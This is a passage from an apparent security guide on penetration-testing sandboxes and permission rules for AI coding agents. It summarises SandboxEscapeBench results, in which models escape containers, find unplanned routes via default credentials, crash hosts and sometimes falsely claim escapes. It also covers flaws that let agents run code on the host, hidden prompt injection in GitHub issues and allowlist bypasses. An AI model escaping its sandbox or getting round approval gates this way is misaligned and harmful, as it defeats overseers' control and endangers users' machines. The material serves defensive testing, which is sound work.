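Kernel flaws can go undiscovered for years and still cause harm after a fix exists. CVE-2024-1086, a flaw in Linux's network-filtering code, was in the kernel for about a decade, according to Blaxel, a vendor of infrastructure for agents. In October 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA flagged its use in ransomware attacks, although fixed kernels were already available. Blaxel advises patching machines that run agent code first, because an attacker must already be able to run code on a machine to use Copy Fail, and agents run code all the time. This reasoning is sound, though Blaxel has a commercial interest in the advice.

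### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues wanted to know how well models exploit weaknesses of these kinds when the weaknesses are present. They built 18 tasks in three layers:

- Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. They use Kubernetes, the most common system of this kind, and matter little for a laptop without it.
- Eight tasks concern the runtime and its settings. They include privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket, a writable host folder, dangerous capabilities and the two runc flaws.
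- Six tasks concern the kernel, including a process list shared with the host and several old kernel flaws that attackers have used to gain administrator rights.

In each run, the model controlled a shell inside a container, usually with administrator rights there. It could reach the host and the internet over the network but had no search tool. The model was told in its prompt that it was in a container, that it should escape, and where on the host to find a marker file, but not which weakness to exploit. A run succeeded only if the model submitted the exact text of the marker, which no process could read without leaving the container. The "host" was itself a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine.

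Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The overall success rate was 0.50 for GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 0.40–0.60), 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.39–0.59) and 0.27 for GPT-5.2 (0.19–0.37).

These averages combine very easy tasks with very hard ones. A security expert had rated every task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need, and two more experts did the same independently. The three agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column below comes from the paper's revised edition, which allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

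| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

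GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped every time at the two easiest levels. Those levels mostly consist of the configuration mistakes described above, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such mistakes arise easily in developer tools and fast-moving agent prototypes. Anyone running a capable model on a laptop with an exposed Docker socket should assume that it can escape if it tries.

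The average success rate of 0.41 at level 3 also combines very different results across tasks. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each solved the same three of the seven tasks in at least four of five attempts and never solved the other four. Knowing which weakness a machine has is therefore more informative than the average rate. A model may still be able to solve a task it failed five times, since five failures set only a loose upper bound on its success rate.

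#### Cost, budget and hints

Many attempts cost about $1, so an attacker or an unmonitored agent can afford a lot of them. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar amount. This pattern holds for the whole set of tasks, but a single weakness may behave quite differently. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model's failure at a small budget does not rule out success at a larger one.

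A tester who uses a model to look for escapes should try both one long attempt and several short ones, because it isn't obvious which is the better use of a budget. In the task with the file-reading capability, successful runs used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that the task may require a minimum amount of work. In the task with the shared process list, successful runs varied widely in length, so several short attempts might work better.

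In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models which weakness was present. Below about 100,000 tokens, this hint sped up both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably, so finding the weakness was a large part of the early work. With more tokens, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks and made little difference to GPT-5. These results support giving the testing model the results of the configuration review and version comparison. The model should also try without them, because GPT-5's results suggest that a hint may narrow a model's search too early.

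#### Models that gave up or claimed success

GPT-5.2's low score is weak evidence that a sandbox would hold against it. The model stopped working before its tokens ran out in 92.3% of its failed runs, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early. About 46% of all GPT-5.2's runs also contained language resembling a refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation. The score therefore reflects the model's tendency to stop early or refuse as well as its skill, and a different prompt might change that tendency.

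Some models reported escapes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 86.7% of its failed runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 66.7%. The marker file showed immediately that these claims were false.

#### Four routes that nobody had planned

During development, models reached the marker in four ways that bypassed the planted weakness. In two of them, the model logged in to the simulated host over the network with default credentials from Vagrant, the tool that had built the virtual machine, once using the well-known password and once using a published key. In the other two, the model was meant to exploit a difficult flaw in an old kernel but exploited an easier flaw in the same kernel.

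The designers responded by disabling password logins, replacing the default key, removing the feature that the easier flaw relied on from one kernel, and removing a capability from the container in another task. For someone testing a laptop, the logins are the more useful warning, because the container's own limits didn't matter when a service on the host accepted a connection from inside. The configuration review should therefore cover any host service the sandbox can reach, along with its passwords and keys. The kernel cases show why a tester shouldn't pass an old kernel after confirming only that one flaw was fixed.

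### The revised results

Marchand and colleagues updated the paper after newer models performed much better. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts, with an overall success rate of 0.84. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 0.68, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.66 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.64, but none of these three solved a level-4 task.

The new models had 40 times as many tokens per attempt as the old ones, so the headline comparison doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more tokens. This matters less to a penetration tester than to someone tracking progress in AI, since a real attacker can choose both the model and the token budget.

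The paper also gives three figures for Claude Opus 4.5 without explaining how they differ. The main text gives an overall rate of 0.49, the full results table gives 0.52, and the revision says the model succeeded on 56% of samples. All three are consistent with the same data. The rates and confidence intervals for individual tasks imply 44 successful runs. Dividing 44 by the 90 planned runs gives 0.49, and dividing it by the 84 runs that the table appears to count gives 0.52. Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%. The last figure is therefore almost certainly a share of tasks, despite the paper's wording, and the matching figure for Mythos Preview is 100%, not 84%. (GPT-5 has a smaller discrepancy, with 0.50 in the text and 0.49 in the table.)

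The paper is also inconsistent about levels 4 and 5, the hardest. Its text reports no successes there among the original models, but its table shows that Opus 4.5 solved one level-5 task in two of five attempts. Opus 4.5 had found one of the unplanned routes in that task, so the text may leave those runs out, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

#### Crashed sandboxes

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with an unresponsive sandbox, usually because the model had tried a destructive exploit early in the run. Crashes also accounted for 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Seven of Mythos Preview's crashes came in its 10 attempts at level 4, which helps to explain why it did worse there than at level 5. Mythos Preview may be limited on these tasks more by clumsiness than by a lack of knowledge, and the 0.84 could understate what a more careful agent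 would do.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent. That seems reasonable for a monitored server, but a laptop user might restart the program and let the agent continue.

Most of the 75 crashes found among the newer models' runs stopped only the container or the software around it, but 18 stopped the whole virtual machine. That virtual machine represented the host, so the equivalent on a laptop would be a frozen computer. A tester should record such a crash as harm to the host, even though the marker remained unread. The crash also can't count as a pass for the escape test, because the attempt ended before producing a result.

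### Limits of the benchmark

The success rates measure how often a model trying to escape exploits a weakness that is present in its container, not how common such weaknesses are. The researchers planted every weakness, chose only publicly documented ones, and told the models to escape. Nobody was monitoring the container, and the models had no need for stealth. The agents were also simple. The paper notes that an agent with web search, persistent memory or better planning might do better, so the rates are not an upper limit.

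The benchmark does not test containers with sensible settings and current software, flaws in hypervisors, leaks through the processor's physical behaviour, or attempts to persuade a person to let the agent out. AISI writes that every successful escape exploited a previously disclosed vulnerability. This follows largely from the choice of tasks, so it is no reason to worry less about unknown flaws.

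### Stronger isolation

According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the kernel-enforced separation of ordinary containers generally too weak to be a strong security boundary on its own. It recommends a hypervisor as the minimum. A container inside the virtual machine can then remove network access and other privileges that the software does not need. The container limits what the agent can do in ordinary use, and the virtual machine limits the damage if the container or the guest kernel fails.

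The NCSC has since published advice specifically for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates it to 20 August 2026 and describes it as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The news site DIGIT reports that the advice grades compute isolation by level. At the lowest level, the agent runs alongside other software with no isolation, and at the highest it has dedicated hardware. The NCSC also warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. The scale is useful for deciding how much isolation a task needs, even though most laptop users won't buy a second computer for their coding agent.

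A Type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a Type 2 hypervisor runs as a program on an ordinary operating system. A security standard from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) rates Type 1 as more secure because it has no host operating system that an attacker could exploit. It also states a preference for processors that help enforce the virtual machine boundary, since hardware support for memory protection can stop some attacks that software alone might miss. A tester should record the hypervisor type and any hardware support a product uses, because the description "runs in a virtual machine" doesn't specify either.

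Marchand and colleagues note that large cloud providers typically run other people's code in microVMs or gVisor rather than plain containers, while much local developer tooling still uses Docker for speed and compatibility. Anthropic similarly uses gVisor for its hosted service Claude.ai (Willison, 2026), whereas Claude Code on a laptop shares the host's kernel.

Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told the magazine of Nutanix, which sells computing infrastructure, that ordinary containers can be appropriate when the workload is trusted, its credentials are tightly limited and its outgoing traffic is constrained. An agent that formats a company's own documents might meet those conditions, but the agent in the bug-fix example would not, because it reads a stranger's repository, installs packages and runs code from both.

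#### A vendor's rerun of the benchmark

Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports the results of running the 18 scenarios under a hypervisor. Edera sells the product it tested, so this isn't an independent replication. The product's "zones" look like containers to the management software, but each is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel.

Edera says its product blocked 16 of the 18 attacks, partly mitigated one and failed to stop one. The company tried 14 of them on a live system and assessed the other four from the product's design. For the live test, it switched on privileged mode, the shared process list, every capability and a mount of the host's whole disk. The capabilities worked, but they gave control only over the zone's own kernel, and changes to that kernel's settings had no effect on the host. But the testers were able to use the mounted disk to read the host's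 password file and change its scheduled jobs.

The company presents this as an escape rate of zero for a properly configured deployment. That claim is fair if nobody mounts a host folder, but a coding agent on a laptop nearly always needs one. Some of the other results are due as much to updates as to the hypervisor. Edera's default kernel is too new to have two of the old flaws, and a patched kernel would stop the same attacks on ordinary containers.

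Edera also doesn't report model success rates for the 18 scenarios under its product. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside a zone, the product's architecture documents and several days to break out by any means except a mounted folder. The model investigated the channels between the zone and the hypervisor but did not escape. This test is more relevant to unknown flaws than the benchmark, but it is a single trial with one model, and Edera ran it on its own product.

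Edera quotes the benchmark paper as saying that correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes remain appropriate isolation for current models. The revised paper does not include this claim and recommends treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

### SharedRoot: a virtual machine with the host's disk inside

Users of Claude Cowork had a mount on their Macs similar to the host disk mount that Edera's testers set up deliberately, but they hadn't asked for it. The security company Accomplish AI found this flaw in 2026 and named it SharedRoot. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) gives the technical account, based on the researchers' explanations.

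According to Anthropic's documentation for a related version of the product, the agent can read and change any file in the folders that the user attaches to a session. Code runs in a Linux virtual machine. On the Mac version that Accomplish AI examined, each session also had its own temporary account without administrator rights and a system-call filter. These measures seem to put several layers of protection between the agent and the rest of the disk.

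However, the product shared the Mac's entire filesystem with the virtual machine, and the share was writable. It was visible only to the virtual machine's administrator account, so nothing but the guest's Linux permissions kept the agent away from files the user had never attached.

The researchers got past those permissions with a recently disclosed flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331. The flaw was in packet-editing code that an ordinary account normally can't use. But the session could create its own user and network namespaces, where it had the network-administration capability the code required. Once the researchers had administrator rights in the guest, they could read and write files across the Mac as the logged-in user, including stored keys and cloud credentials. According to Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI, one short message started the agent, and no permission prompt appeared.

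The researchers reached the user's files through the shared disk without breaking the hypervisor, which kept the guest's processor and memory separate from the Mac's as intended. One kernel flaw was enough to reach those files, so the virtual machine protected them little better than a container would. Anthropic's case for moving Cowork's agent loop to the host relied partly on the virtual machine's control over files, and SharedRoot shows that this control was weaker than it appeared, at least on the Mac.

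Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users had been running local sessions. Anthropic closed the report as informative without issuing a fix, though the latest version of Cowork runs tasks in the cloud by default.

Updating the guest kernel would close this route, but Yomtov argues that it would not solve the problem, because the same part of Linux regularly produces similar flaws, any of which would reopen it. He is surely right that the priority is a more lasting repair, which is to share only the attached folders and enforce that limit on the Mac's side, where an administrator inside the guest can't change it. Preventing sessions from creating such namespaces would remove one route to the vulnerable code. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach also helps, as Anthropic recommends in a passage that Willison quotes.

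A tester can check for this weakness without exploiting a kernel by placing a canary on the host outside the attached folders, logging in to the guest as administrator, and searching every filesystem the guest can mount. If the canary is readable, the host's files depend on the guest kernel for protection. The sandbox passes if even the guest's administrator can reach only the attached folders. The result doesn't depend on whether the guest kernel has a known flaw, so it remains valid after the next update.

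#### Other failures around the virtual machine

Docker Sandboxes, which run agents in microVMs, had several flaws in the parts that connect guest and host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one that affected host folders attached as read-only. The product applied the restriction at only one location inside the guest, and the same folder was writable at another. Ordinary code in the sandbox could therefore change files that the user believed were protected.

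stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes two more serious cases from 2026. One, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10, involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, in the folder-sharing system on macOS. The other, rated 8.7, was in a relay that connects programs in the guest to sockets on the host. The relay checked that a socket was inside the permitted workspace and then looked it up again by name before connecting. A malicious guest could change where the name led between the check and the connection, and so reach a socket elsewhere on the host.

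These cases suggest a few additions to the test for SharedRoot. For a read-only folder, the tester tries to write through every location where it appears in the guest, then compares the digests on the host. For links and sockets, the tester puts a canary file and a harmless listening service outside the workspace and checks whether any path inside the workspace can be made to reach them. The tester also needs to repeat attempts that depend on timing.

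Some published "sandbox escapes" are attacks on the sandbox from the host, rather than an agent getting out. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) covers research by the company Armadin on the Windows version of Cowork. A program already running on the Windows host could instruct the service that manages the virtual machine to run commands inside it as administrator and could remove the limits on network destinations. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

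Armadin's attack starts on the host, outside the sandbox, so it does not count as an escape. It could still help an intruder work inside a virtual machine that the computer's security software may not inspect, and the network limits inside that machine are weaker than they appear. A tester who started with code inside the sandbox would not find this attack, so a test plan that includes attacks from other programs on the host should list the host as a separate starting position.

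## Testing command rules and the host programs that trust an agent's files

The earlier escape tests assumed that hostile code was already running in the sandbox. Most agents also have a permission gate, which checks each proposed command against rules. A penetration test should cover this gate and what happens after a permitted action, because programs outside the sandbox read the files the agent leaves in the workspace.

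### Why rules based on command names fail

An allowlist usually identifies commands by name. It might permit a program that searches for files and leave out one that deletes them. But many command-line programs have several functions, and a rule that permits a program by name permits all of them. A search program may start another program for each file it finds, and a version-control program may load project settings that name further programs to run. In the bug-fix example, the agent can't work without the test runner, which executes whatever code the repository contains.

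Developers often add a denylist, which blocks listed commands or options and permits everything else. It works only if its author knew every dangerous option of every permitted program in the installed version.

Approval prompts are supposed to catch whatever the lists miss, but no prompt appears if the runtime wrongly classes a command as safe. In January 2026 Pillar Security disclosed CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in Cursor that affected its auto-run mode when used with an allowlist. Docker says the flaw refutes the common assumption that anything dangerous will trigger a prompt the user can refuse.

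To test command rules, a tester can read the documentation of each permitted program and mark every function that starts another program, writes a file, loads settings or opens a connection. The tester then requests a harmless use of each function, such as creating an empty file with a random name, and records whether the runtime ran it, blocked it or prompted for approval. The request should go straight to the tool dispatcher where possible, because a refusal by the model would leave the rule untested.

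The tester compares the text of each approval prompt with the action the runtime then carries out. Refusing the prompt or leaving it unanswered should stop the action.

### IBM's tests of two agent products

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Both products tested were proprietary and ran in the cloud, so the findings on isolation concern servers, but the faults in the command rules would be the same on a laptop.

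#### An assistant for GitHub issues

The first product helped developers fix bugs reported as GitHub issues. A developer started the assistant by adding a special tag to an issue. One or more agents read the issue, its comments and a copy of the repository, then proposed where the fault was and how to fix it. The assistant chose one proposal, by majority vote or by asking a model to judge, and posted it as a comment. If the developer had enabled editing, more agents wrote versions of the code changes, and the assistant returned the chosen version for review.

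The testers considered two attackers. The first was a contributor who could read a repository and open issues, but could not change code and needed an owner to apply the tag. The second was an owner who could change code in one repository and might want to reach other people's repositories or the hosting platform. The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the assistant in an isolated environment. They say having the application's code only made their work faster, since a determined attacker could have learned much the same from the assistant's behaviour.

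The assistant could run shell commands from an allowlist. Its developers had built the list from commands that agents often used in benchmark runs, a method that finds useful commands but doesn't test whether they are safe. They left out commands they considered dangerous, banned certain options and blocked the redirection of output, but at least two of the permitted programs could still start other programs through little-known features. In one of these programs, the developers had banned an option that did this but overlooked a similar one. A command that matched the allowlist also skipped the denylist check, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. A contributor could use these faults to run code on the hosting platform just by writing an issue.

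The development team had relied on approval as a safeguard, arguing that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner saw a formatted page, while the model received the raw text behind it. GitHub's formatting language, Markdown, allows text to be hidden from that page. The testers put their instructions in hidden text, so an owner could read the whole page carefully and still approve an attack.

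The assistant also often accepted an error message in an issue even when it did not match the code. An attacker could therefore invent an error and have the assistant change its own copy of the code to fit, which then influenced the fix it proposed. After a failed attack, the assistant's public comment gave detailed feedback, which attackers could use to practise on a repository of their own until they succeeded.

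Once the testers had code running in the assistant's container, they connected from it to an outside server they controlled. The container could also reach internal storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. Existing monitoring did not flag any of this, because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

#### A platform for building agents

The second product let users design chatbot agents, give them tools and publish them. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user of the platform and looked for access beyond what the platform was meant to give. They excluded attacks in which a user simply publishes a malicious agent, since these require no flaw in the platform.

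Two tools, a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, ran arbitrary code on the hosting platform. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to their own server, the model output a warning that it might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The tool builder also had a debugging page that ran the user's code without involving the model, so better safety training could not have stopped code from running there.

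The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and filtered few system calls. It also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage persisted between containers, so one user might have been able to read files from another user's session. A local agent could have the same fault if its sandbox reuses a temporary folder or package cache across projects. A tester can check for this by leaving a marker during a session in one project and looking for it in a session in another.

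#### Repairs

Eykholt and colleagues recommend isolating the agent with an unprivileged account, separate namespaces, kernel-enforced limits and outgoing connections only to listed addresses. They also recommend deciding whether to allow each tool call based on its context, including the user, the repository and the sensitivity of the data. The runtime should check inputs for hidden instructions and compare each tool call with a defined structure and policy. Developers should log the agent's reasoning and actions, which the tested systems did not always do.

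The team gave its findings to the developers but does not report a retest, so its recommended fixes remain unconfirmed. Two products are too few to estimate how common such faults are, but they show that formal review at a large company can miss basic mistakes.

### Rules that check the whole invocation

The command `git show` normally displays a past change to a project. Codex's command-line version treated it as safe and ran it without approval. But some arguments make the command do more than display, and, as Techzine reports, the rule relied only on the name. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid Pillar Security a bounty for it. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, draw the general lesson that a rule should consider the exact invocation and its possible side effects. Such a rule would check:

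- the file on disk that the command's name leads to;
- every argument, in the form the program will receive it;
- the folder and environment variables in which it will run;
- the settings, helpers and plug-ins it will load;
- the files it may change, the programs it may start and the addresses it may contact.

A runtime can check the program, arguments and environment precisely if it starts the program directly. If it passes one long string to a shell, the shell may interpret the string differently from the rule. Side effects are harder to check in advance because they can depend on the contents of a file the program hasn't opened yet, so the operating system should restrict them. For example, a command meant only to display something can run in a sandbox that forbids writes and connections, so a mistake in the rule does little harm.

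Stricter rules also produce more prompts, and the earlier figure of 93% approval suggests that users would approve most of them. It may be better to give the agent a narrower tool, such as one that displays a past change and accepts only the change's identifier as input. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends narrow interfaces for privileged operations instead of unrestricted commands.

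A tester should also check which rule takes effect. The IBM team reviewed OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026 and found policies for the whole installation, for each agent, for each session and for each tool, with complicated rules of precedence. Users could easily weaken a protection by mistake, and an automated audit might not detect this, because the settings would be valid but not what the user intended.

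### How a permitted file leads to an escape

An agent can escape a sandbox without breaking any of its limits. Suppose the agent can write only inside the workspace. It writes a settings file there that names a program to run. Later, the developer's editor reads the file and starts the program on the host, with all the developer's rights.

Editors and other tools have long used project files to determine how to build, test and start a program. Trusting those files was reasonable when the developer or a colleague wrote them, but it is much less reasonable when they can be written by an agent that has just read a stranger's repository.

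#### Pillar Security's seven findings

Cohen and colleagues reproduced seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, and Google's code editor Antigravity. They sort the flaws into four failure modes.

**Denylists.** Antigravity confined its agent with macOS's Seatbelt, using a profile that allowed every operation except those it listed. macOS has too many services and ways to start a program for such a list to be complete, and Pillar found a way to run code outside the sandbox. For any product that uses Seatbelt, a tester needs to know whether the profile allows or denies operations by default.

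Four of the findings involve workspace settings that run code. In Antigravity, the agent wrote a task file that the host later ran automatically, despite a setting called Secure Mode. In Cursor, the agent could do the same by writing hook settings in a folder called `.claude`. The folder is named after Claude Code, a different product, so a tester who examined only Cursor's own settings would have missed this problem.

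Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, looks in the project for a Python interpreter. The agent altered the interpreter, and the extension ran it while searching. Cursor's sandbox also protected git's internal files by path, but git can keep those files in a folder with a different name. The agent used such a folder, and Cursor's git integration ran a helper program named in the folder's settings.

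**Commands considered safe by name.** This was the `git show` flaw in Codex.

**Local daemons.** Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all let the agent reach the Docker daemon, which has the powers over the host described in the previous section. Pillar describes the finding separately in *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026). Package managers, language servers, emulators and local databases can create the same problem. A tester should check what each service reachable from the sandbox can do on the host at a caller's request.

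| Finding | Product | Vendor's repair | Matching control from Pillar's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-by-default Seatbelt profile | Antigravity | None listed | Deny everything, then permit what is needed |
| Editor task file | Antigravity | None listed | Require approval before the agent writes anything the host will run |
| Hook settings | Cursor | Version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) | Treat settings that can start a program as sensitive |
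| Altered Python interpreter | Cursor | Fixed, with a published advisory | Restrict searches that run programs from the workspace |
| Git files under another name | Cursor | Version 3.0.0 | Run helper programs under the agent's own limits |
| `git show` arguments | Codex | Version 0.95.0 | Check the whole invocation |
| Docker socket | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed, with a published advisory | Block privileged daemons unless the task needs them |

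Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff between an agent and the host, so it benefits if customers worry about the risk. But the vendors' responses support its findings. Five of the seven have fixes, and Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid, though it lowered their severity. Pillar gives a single advisory for the Docker flaw in three products, so a tester should check each product separately.

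#### Cymulate's work on agent settings

An agent's settings are an obvious target because they control its sandbox and approval rules. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber), from the security company Cymulate, reports flaws that let attackers exploit these settings in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Most of the attacks start with hostile code or instructions already active inside the sandbox. The attacker changes a settings file, and the change takes effect when the user next starts the agent.

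On Linux, Claude Code made its project settings file read-only inside the sandbox, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have this file, so code in the sandbox could create it and add a hook, which would run on the host at the start of the next session. Cymulate reported the flaw, CVE-2026-25725, on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it 16 days later in version 2.1.2. Its severity is rated 7.7 out of 10. Cymulate recommends protecting the path whether or not a file exists there.

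Gemini CLI gave its container write access to the user's main settings folder, so a change made during work on one project would affect every later session, in any folder. The settings folder also held the user's Google sign-in token, which an attacker could read without waiting for a restart.

Gemini CLI had another flaw on Windows. When it looked for the container software needed to start its sandbox, it searched the current folder before the system folders. A repository could include a program with the expected name, and Gemini CLI would run it on the host before any sandbox existed. Code inside a running sandbox could also put such a program in the workspace, to be run on the host when Gemini CLI restarted.

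If a project had no settings folder, the agent's file-editing tool in Codex could create one without approval. One setting names a command to run after each of the agent's turns, usually to display a notification. Codex runs that command outside the sandbox while still reporting that the sandbox is on. Other settings could switch off the sandbox, the approval prompts and the warning about full access.

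Only Anthropic confirmed and patched its flaw. When Cymulate published on 7 April 2026, Google had acknowledged the report but given no decision. OpenAI had closed the Codex report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the settings file required approval. Cymulate replied that no approval prompt appears when the folder doesn't yet exist. Cymulate sells a product that simulates these attacks, so it too has a commercial interest. A tester can settle the disagreement in a few minutes by trying the installed version with and without the folder. The tested products may have changed since April.

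The Codex case shows why a tester must try each path with every tool that can write. Claude Code's shell commands and its built-in file tools follow different rules, so one may be able to change a settings file that the other cannot.

### A harmless test of one file

In the bug-fix example, the tester sets up a simulated computer with the repository, the developer's editor and the agent installed. The tester then checks whether anything on the host acts on an editor task file that the agent writes.

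1. **List the writable files.** From inside the sandbox, the tester tries to create and change files throughout the workspace, using both the shell and the agent's editing tool. The list includes files that don't exist yet. The repository has no task file, but suppose the agent can create one.
2. **Identify the readers.** The tester opens the project in the editor, saves a file, records a change in git and restarts the agent, while a monitor notes which host programs look for files in the workspace. Here the monitor shows that the editor looks for a task file whenever the folder opens.
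3. **Place a marker.** Through the agent, the tester creates a task whose only effect is to save a random value in a canary folder on the simulated host. The sandbox cannot reach this folder.
4. **Repeat ordinary events.** The tester opens the folder again and repeats the other actions from step 2. Some host programs act only after a restart or a delay, so the test shouldn't end as soon as the file is written.
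5. **Record what happened.** The tester notes whether the write succeeded, whether any prompt appeared and what it displayed, whether the value reached the canary folder, and which program put it there.

| Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The sandbox refuses the write | The file is protected from that tool |
| The write succeeds, but the value never appears | No escape through the programs and events tried |
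| The editor asks before running the task | The user is the last safeguard; check whether the prompt shows the full command and its origin |
| The value appears without a prompt | Escape |

As a control, the tester places an identical task file by hand and runs it from the editor, which should make the value appear.

The monitor has to cover the whole simulated host. Pirch and colleagues found that a monitor attached to one process could miss its child processes, and that it also missed containers because the Docker daemon started them. They solved this by following all child processes and Docker commands. That would still miss this escape, because the task would be started by the editor, which is not a child of the agent.

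After a fix, the tester repeats the test with the file present, with it absent and, if the host program accepts another name, with it renamed. Claude Code's protection failed when the settings file was absent, and Cursor's failed when git's files were in a folder with an unusual name.

### What a source-code audit adds

Zhang and colleagues measured how many known flaws an automated audit of an agent's source code could find. They started with all 602 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and, usually, its fix) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For 446 of them, the researchers could recover usable source code from just before the fix.

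They used two existing analysis tools. Semgrep looks for patterns in the text and structure of code, and CodeQL runs queries on a database built from a program. The researchers studied the 229 advisories from before 1 April and wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for faults typical of agents. Together these make up ClawAudit. They then ran each tool once on the 217 later advisories, which they had not used to write the rules.

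On the later advisories, the new rules raised recall, the share of known flaws that a tool detects, from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. With the new rules, recall on the earlier advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the later ones, so the rules generalised beyond the earlier cases.

However, the definition of a detection was generous. A tool got credit for reporting anything in a file that the fix had changed, even on an unrelated line, so a tool that reports many problems will sometimes get credit by luck. On OpenClaw's code as of June 2026, Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. The researchers checked 25 findings from each tool and judged three from each correct, a precision of 12%. At ten minutes per finding, checking the Semgrep results alone would take about 580 hours.

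True precision could be even lower, because the researchers spread their sample across the different rules, and the rules that fired most often produced no correct findings. A finding also counted as correct if the code matched the fault the rule described, whether or not anyone could exploit it. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one that looks for a sandbox switched off by default, so a tester with limited time should begin with those.

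ClawAudit did best on flaws that follow a recognisable pattern in the code. Across all 446 advisories, Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 flaws involving symbolic links, while the new rules found 13. But of the 16 flaws caused by an incomplete denylist, the new rules found only six in Semgrep and eight in CodeQL. A denylist with a missing entry looks correct unless the reader knows what it should contain. The option that the GitHub assistant's developers forgot to ban is one such flaw, and a person with the program's manual might find it quickly.

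Reading the source can also suggest tests that few testers would otherwise think of, such as deleting a settings file before trying to write to it. But testers can't learn from the agent's code how a separate editor or git integration will treat a file, so they need a live test with a marker for that.

### Tests of OpenClaw's behaviour

#### Forty-seven hostile scenarios

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with six models on 47 hostile scenarios, including disguised commands, credential theft and changes to startup files. They ran each scenario with and without an approval layer they built. The layer had an allowlist, a check of the command's apparent intent, a set of patterns for risky commands and a guard for high-risk tools. It blocked the most dangerous actions and required human approval for others.

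| Model | Attacks stopped without the layer | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the approval layer. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the layer stopped only one more attack out of 47. It examined each tool call separately, so it could miss an attack split into innocent-looking steps. Commands on its allowlist skipped the other checks unless they touched sensitive paths. The allowlist included a common test runner, so it had the same weakness as rules based on names. The paper leaves testing with human operators to future work, so these results do not account for users who approve prompts without reading them.

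The paper reports an average defence rate of 17% against sandbox escape. The text bases this figure on three scenarios, although the appendix lists seven in that category. Three scenarios on six models give 18 results, so 17% corresponds to three successful defences. The "sandbox" was a designated folder, and in the tests without the extra layer, the researchers logged attempts to reach files outside it but did not block them. The figure therefore shows how rarely models declined a request to open a file outside the folder, and it is no evidence about sandboxes that the operating system enforces. Shan and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that such agents should run in containers or virtual machines.

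#### Sixteen attacks on four agents

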